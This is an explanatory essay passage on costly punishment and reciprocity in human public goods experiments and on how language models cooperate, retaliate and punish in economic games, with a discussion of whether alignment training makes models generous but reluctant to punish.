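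The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, it ranged from a 44% cut in earnings in one version of the game to a 29% gain in another. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict the effect of punishment in the second, and it explained about half of the variation. They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public for predictions, but none of them beat the model, and the academics did no better than the public.

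Whether players could talk mattered more than three times as much to the predictions as any other feature, and being able to talk consistently made punishment more beneficial. Having more rounds helped only if players could talk. The cost and strength of punishment, which many researchers have studied, made almost no difference. Talking may help players agree on what they expect from one another and whom to punish, but the experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

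Punishment can also lower earnings at first but raise them over time. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups that could punish earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval. Earnings then rose in the groups that could punish, but stayed flat in groups with no sanctions and in groups that expressed disapproval privately. One reason may be that punishment increases cooperation more over longer periods. In an experiment by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, with groups of three, punishment had a *d* of 0.71 for cooperation over 10 rounds and 1.95 over 50. Most experiments last about 10 rounds, so they probably end while groups are still paying to establish a norm and before they have benefited much from it.

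Rewards do not have this problem, because the money goes to the recipient. If giving up one token gives the recipient three, the group gains two. A reward that only transfers money creates no such gain. According to *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, Jana Vyrastekova and Daan van Soest found that rewards increased cooperation only when they were worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. Sefton and others found that rewards raised cooperation only temporarily. In both experiments, players did not know who had rewarded them, so nobody could build a reputation for generosity. Rewards tend to work better when the same people meet repeatedly and know who gave what.

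### Punishment between two people

The case for paying to punish is weaker still with only two players. In 2008 Anna Dreber, Rand and others let pairs of players cooperate, defect or pay to punish in each round. According to the summary in *When Punishment Pays*, players who did not punish earned more than those who did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to punishers, because people who meet more defectors have more reason to punish and would have earned less anyway.

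*When Punishment Pays* objects instead that two players can already sustain full cooperation through tit-for-tat, so an option that costs both of them money can hardly improve on it. On this view, the experiment gives no reason to think punishment is a mistake in larger groups.

Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, tested whether punishment works better when one player is more powerful and can hurt the other more. They still found that cooperating with a defector was the best way to get him to cooperate. Punishing him as well brought no further benefit, and in some conditions it made him more likely to defect again and to punish back.

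### When punished players strike back

Most punishment experiments prevent feuds by not telling participants who punished them and giving them no chance to respond. In 2008 Nikos Nikiforakis let punished players in a public goods game punish the punisher. Balliet and colleagues list four effects on cooperation from this experiment, without naming the conditions. Two are large, 1.03 for groups that changed every round and 1.63 for groups that stayed together. The other two, 0.21 and 0.51, almost certainly come from the version in which players could strike back. If so, the possibility of revenge removed between two-thirds and four-fifths of punishment's benefit to cooperation.

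Feuds start the same way as the endless alternation between two tit-for-tat players. If each punishment provokes an equal one with probability 0.5, the original punishment leads to one more on average, so the group needs eight extra tokens of contributions instead of four for every token of the original punishment. If the probability is 0.8, it needs twenty.

Costly punishment can also do far more damage than withholding cooperation. Two players who only defect still earn 1 each per round. If each also pays 1 to take 3 from the other, both end the round with −3. Withholding cooperation only deprives people of what they would have gained by cooperating, but a feud can leave them worse off than if they had never met. This may partly explain why vengeful countries fight more, although the survey data cannot show that.

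Mistakes make feuds more likely, as does the tendency to see more intention behind harm than behind help. Suppose each side believes it is only getting even but sees every injury as 20% worse than it was. After ten exchanges, the retaliation is about six times as severe as the original offence.

### When is punishment needed?

In a group, withholding cooperation hurts other cooperators as well as the free rider. In the earlier public goods example, a lone free rider ends with 50 tokens and the three contributors with 30. If one contributor responds by also keeping her tokens, the free rider drops to 40, but the two remaining contributors drop to 20. She gains 10, so nobody can tell whether she is punishing or free riding. If she instead pays 5 tokens to remove 15 from the free rider, the free rider drops to 35 and the other two contributors lose nothing. *When Punishment Pays* argues on this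 basis that punishment is useful in groups though not in pairs.

A free rider in this game gains 10 tokens by not contributing, so taking 12 from him, at a cost of 4, is enough to deter him. If everyone expects this, everyone contributes, each player ends with 40 tokens and nobody spends anything on punishment. But somebody has to pay for promised rewards in every round in which people cooperate. Punishment therefore costs the least where almost everybody already cooperates, and the most where few people do.

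There is some evidence that the threat of punishment, rather than the experience of it, sustains cooperation. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, players who found out only at the end of the session how much others had punished them cooperated as much as players who found out after every round. Since the first group could not have learned from being punished, the expectation of punishment must have been enough. They also kept paying to punish, although this could not change how anyone behaved during the session. This is hard to explain if they punished to raise their own later earnings, and it fits the view that they simply wanted to punish.

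However, a threat of punishment always has some cost. If each of four players accidentally fails to contribute 5% of the time, almost one round in five will have at least one accidental free rider. A group that punishes every accident keeps paying for punishment and risks starting a feud each time.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill kept cooperation high over many rounds, even though nobody could punish. The participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, however, and may have been unusually willing to do what a message asked.

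Reward and punishment also seem to work well together. In *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018) had outsiders reward or punish the players in a public goods game with 280 students. Cooperation rose greatly when the outsiders could do both. Alsobay and colleagues likewise found that punishment had a more positive effect on earnings when players could also reward one another.

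The people who punish need not be the people who return cooperation, and a group needs far fewer people to punish than to return cooperation. In the four-person game, one player willing to spend 4 tokens can deter a free rider, but the pot is full only if all four contribute. The few who punish would bear the whole cost of punishing, and would also be exposed to revenge if the others can find out who they are.

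## How do language models respond to kind and unkind partners?

Researchers choose *p* and *q* when they simulate simple agents, but they have to measure them in a language model, a program that learns to predict text and can then act for its users. They describe a game to the model in words, tell it what the other player did and ask for its next choice. One model can play thousands of rounds against kind and unkind partners, so samples can be large. But nobody pays the model, so anything it sacrifices is only a number in the prompt, the text it receives.

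In early experiments, Akata and colleagues had models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play two-person games against one another and against people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that capable models in these experiments did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games where players have to coordinate. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices in trust, fairness and cooperation games resembled those of people. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first, according to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026). Companies have since replaced all these models, and later results vary so much between models that no early finding holds for language models in general.

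### Cooperating after cooperation and after defection

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. Ten of these are cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others in which each player can gain at the group's expense. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds and listed every earlier move. To keep models from reacting to words like "cooperate", Affonso labelled the options with random pairs of letters, such as J and F, and shuffled their order in each round.

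Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. Each pairing played each game five times. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once per game.

Affonso used the cooperation games to calculate how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated (*p*) and after its partner defected (*q*). These games measure withholding cooperation, not costly punishment, so a low *q* is no evidence that a model would give up some of its own payoff to harm anyone.

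Affonso sorted the models into four main types, and added moderate and weak reciprocators for those that fell in between.

| Type | Number of models | Example | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | 3 | Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | 1 | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 14.3% | 22.2% |
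| Moderate reciprocator | 6 | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Weak reciprocator | 2 | GPT-5.3 (OpenAI) | 34.0% | 1.8% |

A strict reciprocator returns cooperation more than 60% of the time and cooperates after fewer than 10% of defections. Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to tit-for-tat. A grudge-holder also returns cooperation but almost never cooperates after a defection, much like a player who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. An unconditional defector defects whatever its partner does. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whether its partner had cooperated or defected, so its low rate of cooperation after defections is not evidence of reciprocity. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defections than after cooperation, and a partner could exploit that by defecting.

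Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders can be hard to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181. They fall into different types, though chance could easily produce a difference that small. GPT-4.1 meets the numerical definition of a grudge-holder, with a *q* of 1.5%, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. The difference is clearer in large samples. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after five or six of 1,875 defections, and Claude Haiku 4.5 after about 120 of 2,370.

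If one disposition governed both responses, the models that most reliably return cooperation should also most reliably withhold it after a defection. In Affonso's figures, the correlation between returning cooperation (*p*) and withholding it after a defection (1 − *q*) is about 0.18 across the 25 models, and 0.03 without Llama 3.3 70B. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the full set is wide, from about −0.23 to 0.54, and the evidence is weaker still because models from the same company tend to resemble one another. The measure also makes a link harder to detect. A general readiness to cooperate raises both *p* and *q*, as goodwill does in people, and *q* is below 10% for 20 of the 25 models, which leaves little variation to correlate. Because *q* varies so little, *p* − *q* mostly follows *p*.

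The opening move is the closest thing to a baseline in these games, since the partner has not yet been kind or unkind. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the first round of every game. It cooperated slightly less often after a partner's cooperation and almost never after a defection. Measured from its opening move, its reciprocity consists almost entirely of withdrawing cooperation, but kind treatment could not have raised a rate that was already 100%. The opening move is also an imperfect baseline, because even a selfish player might cooperate at first to encourage cooperation in later rounds.

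### The last round

The final round helps separate strategic cooperation from cooperation that persists when it can no longer raise a player's score. A partner cannot respond to the last move, so a player who cares only about its own score defects. If both players foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. People follow it only partly, and typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

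| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation did not drop in the last round. Its 57% cooperation rate is an average over all partners, including those that always defect, and matches what its overall *p* and *q* predict if about 60% of its partners had cooperated in the previous round. Affonso interprets the absence of a drop as cooperation that the model pursues for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not apply backward induction to these games. The model usually cooperated in the tenth round with partners that had cooperated in the ninth.

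Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 games, which distorts its *p* because *p* pools all the rounds. If partners cooperated about as often in round 9 as earlier, Gemini 3 Pro returned cooperation about 87% of the time before the last round and never in it. This pattern resembles weak reciprocity, which serves self-interest. The Gemini 3 models' written explanations also shifted in the last round, from words like "trust" and "reputation" to words like "strategic" and "defect".

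A benchmark called CoopEval suggests that self-interest is more widespread among models. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), Tewolde and colleagues tested models from six families in four social dilemmas, and all of them defected unless the experimenters added a mechanism to support cooperation, such as repeating the game. This fits Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour better than Claude Opus 4.6's. The comparison is limited, though, because a model in a one-off simultaneous game has no earlier cooperation to repay, unlike a model whose partner has just cooperated in round 9.

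### How much the setting matters

The large gaps in Affonso's data, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, are far too wide to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less reliable, because the nine larger models played each fixed strategy only once per game, which left between 56 and 90 cooperation games for each model. These models also faced different partners than the sixteen cheaper models did, and a model's *p* and *q* depend partly on its partners. Many of the rounds after a defection come from games against partners who kept defecting, and few people would keep cooperating with them either. A low *q* in such games is weak evidence of how a model would treat a reliable partner who defected once.

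Pooling ten different games could also create patterns that exist in none of them. Llama 3.3 70B's reversed response is too large to be sampling noise over more than 3,000 rounds. But if the model cooperated more in the games where partners defected more, the pooled figures could look reversed even if it reciprocated a little in each game.

Another limit is that Affonso used only one, neutral description of each game. Affonso planned to test cover stories, stated goals and personality instructions but did not run them at scale. Other experiments suggest that these could make a large difference. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, using a cover story and instructions from an earlier experiment with people. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in at least 43% of rounds in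 their study, but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games, where it counted as an unconditional defector.

De Melo and colleagues used scripted partners to control how kind each one was. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections. An extortionate partner exploited the model often and cooperated just enough to keep cooperation worthwhile for the model. They also told the model whether the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, and showed it a picture of the partner's face after each round.

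In the first experiment, with Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, players cooperated in 74% of rounds with the generous script and less than half as often with the extortionate one. Of the variation in cooperation that other factors did not explain, the partner's script accounted for 96% in Claude 3.5, 72% in GPT-4o, 32% in Gemini 2.0 Flash and 18% in people. Repeated runs of one model differ much less than different people do, so any factor will seem to explain more of a model's variation. The higher percentages therefore do not show that models are more reciprocal than people.

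GPT-4o also relied heavily on reputation, which explained 66% of its remaining variation, compared with less than 2% for people. A model that defects because it read that its partner is competitive is not responding to how the partner treated it. The same agent can therefore look like a strong reciprocator in one experiment and a poor judge of its partner in another.

To check whether the models understood the game, de Melo and colleagues added a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so defecting is a mistake. The older models did not cooperate consistently in it, which suggests that some of their defections elsewhere came from misreading the payoffs rather than retaliation. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, cooperated almost uniformly. In the prisoner's dilemma, these reasoning models still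 responded to the partner's script and reputation, and in the last round some kept cooperating while others systematically defected.

Results for one model may not carry over to its successor either. Affonso found that cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations. Neither experiment includes a model released since the middle of 2026, so their figures may not apply to the newest systems.

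### Returning money and rejecting offers

Repaying trust is a clearer test of positive reciprocity than cooperating in a repeated game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) made models the second mover in a trust game and asked how much they would return. It also estimated how much each model expected a typical second mover to return. A statistical model built on those expectations predicted the amounts GPT-4.1 returned. GPT-4.1 may therefore return money because it reproduces what it treats as normal human behaviour. People also follow norms, so this doesn't rule out reciprocity, but the result would then depend on which behaviour the model treats as normal.

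*Social Priors* (2026) examines how a partner's record affects trust when a model moves first and has $10 to send. It compares a "prosocial" version of the model, shaped by favourable descriptions of people who use AI, with an "antisocial" version shaped by unfavourable ones. When the partner had reciprocated in ten earlier exchanges, the prosocial version sent about $8.60. The antisocial version sent $7.30 if that partner was a person described in general terms, but only $3.70 if the partner was described as a user of an AI assistant. The description of the partner therefore changed the model's response to identical behaviour.

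When the record showed that the partner had exploited the other player in three exchanges, both the prosocial and antisocial versions sent nothing. When it showed ten such exchanges, the antisocial version still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial version sent $4.30. More evidence of exploitation should not make a partner seem more trustworthy, so the $4.30 is hard to interpret as forgiveness. A small change in the prompt can evidently produce a different pattern of reciprocity.

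Affonso's trust games mostly measure sending money, not repaying it. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59, slightly above the average for Anthropic's models, but it cooperated in only about a fifth of rounds in the cooperation games, so its behaviour in one kind of game was a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

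Rejecting a low ultimatum offer is costly punishment, but Affonso reports only what models offered in that game, not how often they rejected offers. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, close to the human average of 40%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models every possible offer below half, for sums of several sizes, and asked them to accept or reject in one word. Like people, most models rejected more often after prompts or similar steering intended to induce sadness or disgust.

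The match between models and people is weaker evidence than it looks. The ultimatum game is among the most studied games in economics, and *Sparks of Rationality* raises the possibility that models learned the usual effects of sadness and disgust from descriptions of earlier experiments. The induced emotion also had nothing to do with the proposer, so the experiment measures how mood changes the rejection rate, not how the model responds to being treated unkindly. And models, like people, may reject offers for other reasons, such as a dislike of unequal splits.

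### Paying to punish

Experiments that let models pay to punish have had conflicting results. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with 1,017 human ones, and found that the models punished more than people did. Each participant had 10 points and watched a dictator divide 30 points with somebody else. The participant could accept the division or pay a stated price, from 0 to 9 points, to cut the dictator's earnings to zero.

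People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models behaved as if they were applying a rule, in that they did not punish a 15:15 split but punished 16:14 almost as readily as 20:10. Price affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

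Price may have mattered less because the points are worth nothing to a model, whereas a person who pays 9 of her 10 points goes home with less money. Even so, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price than the others.

Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. Among unfair divisions, more negative ratings went with more punishment, with a correlation of −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people. Asking for the ratings also made most of the models punish more, which Liu and colleagues regard as evidence that emotion guides the choice. But this could also happen without emotion if a model keeps its answers consistent, since a text that has just described a division as very unpleasant is more likely to continue with punishment.

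In this game, the dictator had done nothing to the participant, so the experiment tests whether models will pay to enforce fairness between other people, which is part of strong reciprocity. It doesn't show whether a model would pay to punish someone who had mistreated it.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models both reward and punish each other. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either gave another member one token as a reward or took three away as punishment.

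| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. The models without extra reasoning were particularly unlikely to punish. GPT-4o agents never punished anyone, although only about half of their contributions reached 15 tokens, so they had less generous members to punish.

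The ratio exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Llama 3.3 70B's agents contributed almost everything, so there was almost nobody to punish. Punishment also makes the group poorer, whereas rewards in this game cost the group nothing, so an agent that rewards everybody and is rewarded by everybody ends up where it started. The ratio also doesn't show how much the agents spent in total, or whether they rewarded high contributors more than others, as positive reciprocity would require.

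DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini appear in both studies. Each punished more than people did in Liu and colleagues' dictator experiment and relied on punishment less than people did in the public goods game. The available choices probably explain much of this difference, because punishing was the only way to object to an unfair division in the dictator experiment, while agents in the public goods game could encourage contributions by rewarding them. The request to rate emotions probably widened the gap. An experimenter would have to give the same model both games with the same options and wording to find out how much each difference matters.

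Llama 3.3 70B raises a similar problem for positive reciprocity. It contributed more than people in this game, but was the only model in Affonso's study that cooperated less after cooperation than after defection. Only one of the two experiments allowed sanctions, and the prompts differed. Such a large reversal suggests that neither experiment alone shows a stable disposition in the model.

Teo tested whether punishment helps groups of language models cooperate, using six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game, and in one condition they could spend one token to remove three from another member. Separately, Teo told agents how much the others would contribute and asked how much they would contribute. The slope of their answers shows how much more an agent gives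 for each extra token the others contribute.

| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra contribution per extra token from others | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Change in final contributions when punishment is available | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.5 | about +12 |
| Extra punishment received per extra token contributed | +0.62 | +0.54 | −0.25 | Varies between societies |

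Larger models matched others' contributions more closely, and the largest did so about as much as people do. Making punishment available slightly lowered contributions at every size, whereas in experiments with people it raises them a great deal. At three of the sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more, and even this did not raise its groups' contributions. In this model family, positive reciprocity became more human-like with size while costly punishment remained weak or misdirected, although the two measures are too different to calculate a correlation between them.

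Teo also found almost no relation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, and took this as a sign that the agents do not retaliate. However, the prompt for the punishment decision listed only the current round's contributions, so the agents did not know whether they had been punished, and the design could not have detected retaliation. The punishment levels are also uncertain, because Teo's program counted any answer it couldn't read as zero.

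When models write the rules themselves, they also seem to prefer alternatives to punishing defectors directly. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents deliberated about how to govern themselves in three simulated environments. None of the 30 runs produced a rule under which one agent would punish another at its own expense. The agents proposed many penalties but left the simulation or an overseer to impose them. Punishment between agents was an available option, since an automated search that evolved rules did arrive at it. People also often leave punishment to a third party, such as a court, which avoids the feuds that follow when players strike back.

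Agents can also protect themselves by withholding cooperation. Ng and Shen summarise work by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation among model agents in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% when the agents could cut their links to defectors. The system also tracked reputations, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from cutting links and how much from knowing who the defectors were.

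## Has alignment training made language models generous but reluctant to punish?

Most of the language models that could both reward and punish one another preferred to reward, possibly because of how companies train them. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use alignment training to make its behaviour more helpful, harmless or principled. In the most common method, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model does much of the judging, using a written list of principles.

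According to the alignment hypothesis, alignment training makes models generous but discourages them from punishing. People who want a helpful assistant tend to prefer answers that give something, and people who want a harmless one give lower ratings to answers that hurt somebody. If a model applies these preferences in economic games, it will share money readily and hesitate to destroy another player's earnings. Giving and punishing would then no longer go together in the model, even if they did in the human writing it first learned from.

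### What the hypothesis predicts

In its simplest form, the hypothesis implies that an aligned model treats everyone well, including partners who cheat it. A more careful form predicts only that the model won't pay to harm a cheat, and allows it to stop cooperating with him. The earlier formula with a baseline concern for the partner shows how a single change could produce such a model:

model's utility = its payoff + (*a* + *Y* × *k*) × partner's payoff.

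*a* is general goodwill, *Y* is sensitivity to reciprocity, and *k* is the partner's kindness, from −0.5 for the unkindest act to +0.5 for the kindest. Suppose *Y* is 1.5 and training raises *a* from 0 to 0.8 without changing *Y*. If each game is played once with the payoffs used earlier, the model would make the following choices.

| Situation | Goodwill of 0 | Goodwill of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner has done nothing yet | Defects | Cooperates |
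| Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperated | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner defected | Defects | Defects |
| Trust game, partner sent everything | Keeps the money | Returns money |
| Ultimatum game, offer of 2 out of 10 | Rejects | Accepts |

After a defection, the trained model puts a weight of 0.8 − 0.75, or 0.05, on the partner's payoff. Cooperating would lower its own payoff by 1 and raise the partner's by 2, which is worth only 0.1 to it, so it defects. After an offer of 2 out of 10, *k* is −0.3 and the weight is 0.35. Accepting is worth 2 + 0.35 × 8, or 4.8, and rejecting is worth 0, so it accepts. Goodwill alone can therefore make a model generous and unwilling to give up payoff to punish, while it withholds cooperation from defectors. It would cooperate with them only if *a* rose above 1.25.

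Training might instead make a model more reluctant to harm others without adding any goodwill. The model would then accept low offers but give no more than before to a partner who has been neither kind nor unkind. Experiments need to include such neutral partners to distinguish this effect from added goodwill.

A proper test would put the same model through the same games before and after alignment training, with kind, neutral and unkind partners, and would let it pay to reduce a partner's earnings. Both versions would need the same prompt, preferably an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, because a model doesn't reliably follow instructions before alignment training. About 350 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in punishment from 40% to 30%, but the result would apply to only one model. The test should therefore be repeated on several unrelated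 models. If each were equally likely to punish more or less after training, six would all punish less only once in 64 times.

### Models before and after training

Teo made part of this comparison by running each size of Qwen 2.5 as both a base model, which has had no alignment training, and an instruction-tuned model. In the public goods game, the tuned models contributed more in the first round, which serves as a baseline. The size of the coefficients suggests that Teo measured contributions as a share of the 20 tokens. If so, the tuned models contributed about 5 tokens more in the first round and about 3 more in rounds 6 to 10. Tuning affected the first-round contribution more than model size did, and more than describing the game in cooperative or competitive terms.

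Tuning also made the largest model respond to the prospect of further rounds. Once tuned, it contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, while the base models contributed about the same in both. Part of the gap between base and tuned models may come from the prompts, because Teo asked the tuned models a question but gave the base models a sentence to finish. Teo's results on punishment cover only the tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning made models less willing to punish.

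The best-known evidence that alignment training discourages action comes from moral dilemmas. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems and more inclined to do nothing in the dilemmas. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. Affonso, citing the same work, puts this bias at 45 percentage points for models and 5 for people.

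Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned to be a chatbot had a strong omission bias. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, so further training does not always create the bias. But this is one family of models, and the comparison can't show which part of chatbot training was responsible. In their published abstract (reproduced on the website Ethical Psychology, 2025), they claim only "some evidence" that tuning induces the bias.

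Models that are altruistic in group problems and slow to act in dilemmas look much like the ones the hypothesis describes, but a preference for inaction is different from a reluctance to harm. The models in Cheung's study preferred to do nothing whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This omission bias could make a model slow to punish, but it would not explain generosity, because a model that merely preferred inaction would keep its money.

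The bias also varies widely among models that have all had chatbot training. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions that reversed what would happen if nobody acted. In one version, a friend will put down an injured deer only if you ask him to, and in the other, he will do it unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" to both asking him and stopping him prefers inaction itself, because the deer is left to suffer in the first version and killed in the second.

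Gemma 3 12B did this in 55% of the dilemmas and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. Larger models did it less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did it in 11% of the dilemmas and the 8-billion-parameter version in 49%. If chatbot training causes the bias, its effect must depend heavily on the model. Lee and colleagues did not compare models before and after that training.

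Two of their eight models also played Affonso's cooperation games. GPT-4o Mini preferred inaction in 45% of the dilemmas and cooperated in about half of its rounds, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had low rates of both. The hypothesis would predict this pairing of generosity with inaction, but two models are too few to establish a correlation.

### Training a model to be moral

Researchers can also choose which moral principles to train into a model. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, further trained an instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with explicit moral rewards. One reward was utilitarian and equalled the two players' total payoff. The other was deontological, or rule-based, and penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

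With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating raises the players' combined payoff from 3 to 4 against a cooperator and from 2 to 3 against a defector, so a utilitarian model should always cooperate. The deontological rule forbids defecting only against cooperators, so the model may treat defectors either way. After training, the utilitarian models cooperated regardless of what their partner did, and the deontological ones mostly defected after a defection.

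So training can make a model return cooperation reliably without making it forgiving. Whether ordinary alignment training does this depends on what the people rating its answers object to. If they object to cheating a cooperative partner but not to refusing to cooperate with a cheater, the model will learn something close to the deontological rule.

The hypothesis also requires lessons learned in conversation to carry over to games, and such transfer is unreliable. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises Tennant and colleagues for testing their models only on similar games. In *Pedagogical Games*, a model trained only on a numerical, repeated public goods game took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings, but training on a two-player game of reciprocity did not have this effect. These studies test transfer out of games rather than into them, so they give reason for caution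 about the hypothesis but don't refute it.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives some support to the claim that alignment training makes models generous. GPT-4o, which had already had alignment training, cooperated too readily and responded little to incentives. Training it on a small set of examples, built from the choices of imaginary self-interested and moral players, shifted its behaviour. Any generosity that alignment training instils may therefore not survive further training.

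### Evidence against the simple version

Heavily aligned models often refuse to cooperate with partners who cheat them. In Affonso's games, 20 of the 25 models cooperated after fewer than 10% of their partners' defections. This rules out the idea that alignment training makes models kind to everybody, but not the narrower claim that it makes them reluctant to carry out costly punishment.

A bigger problem is that alignment training in general can't explain why some models are generous and others are not. All 25 models had been through some form of it, yet the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. The four larger Anthropic models were within 2.5 percentage points of one another, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated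 less than 7% of the time.

Particular kinds of alignment training might make models generous but reluctant to punish. Affonso suggests that constitutional AI produces more consistent behaviour than other companies' methods, but acknowledges being unable to identify the cause from the data, because companies also differ in their training text, model size and how much they train models to reason. Affonso also could not tell whether Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after defections because of its training text or its alignment training.

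The evidence on costly punishment is also mixed. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment had all undergone alignment training, yet they punished unfair dictators more than people did. GPT-3.5's odds of punishing were about 35 times the human odds. This should not have happened if alignment training had made models generally averse to harming others. But in the public goods game with rewards, most models punished little.

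Affonso's public dataset could add to this evidence because it covers rejections in the ultimatum game and a game in which players can punish on behalf of someone else. It would show how much models differ in their readiness to punish, but not whether alignment training causes those differences.

### Rival explanations

A model may avoid punishing because of how the experimenter words the option. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the choices from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. Cheung and colleagues found that models tended to answer "no", whichever action that favoured, though an earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o was an exception. Some of the apparent differences in how readily models punish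 could therefore come from a bias towards one word.

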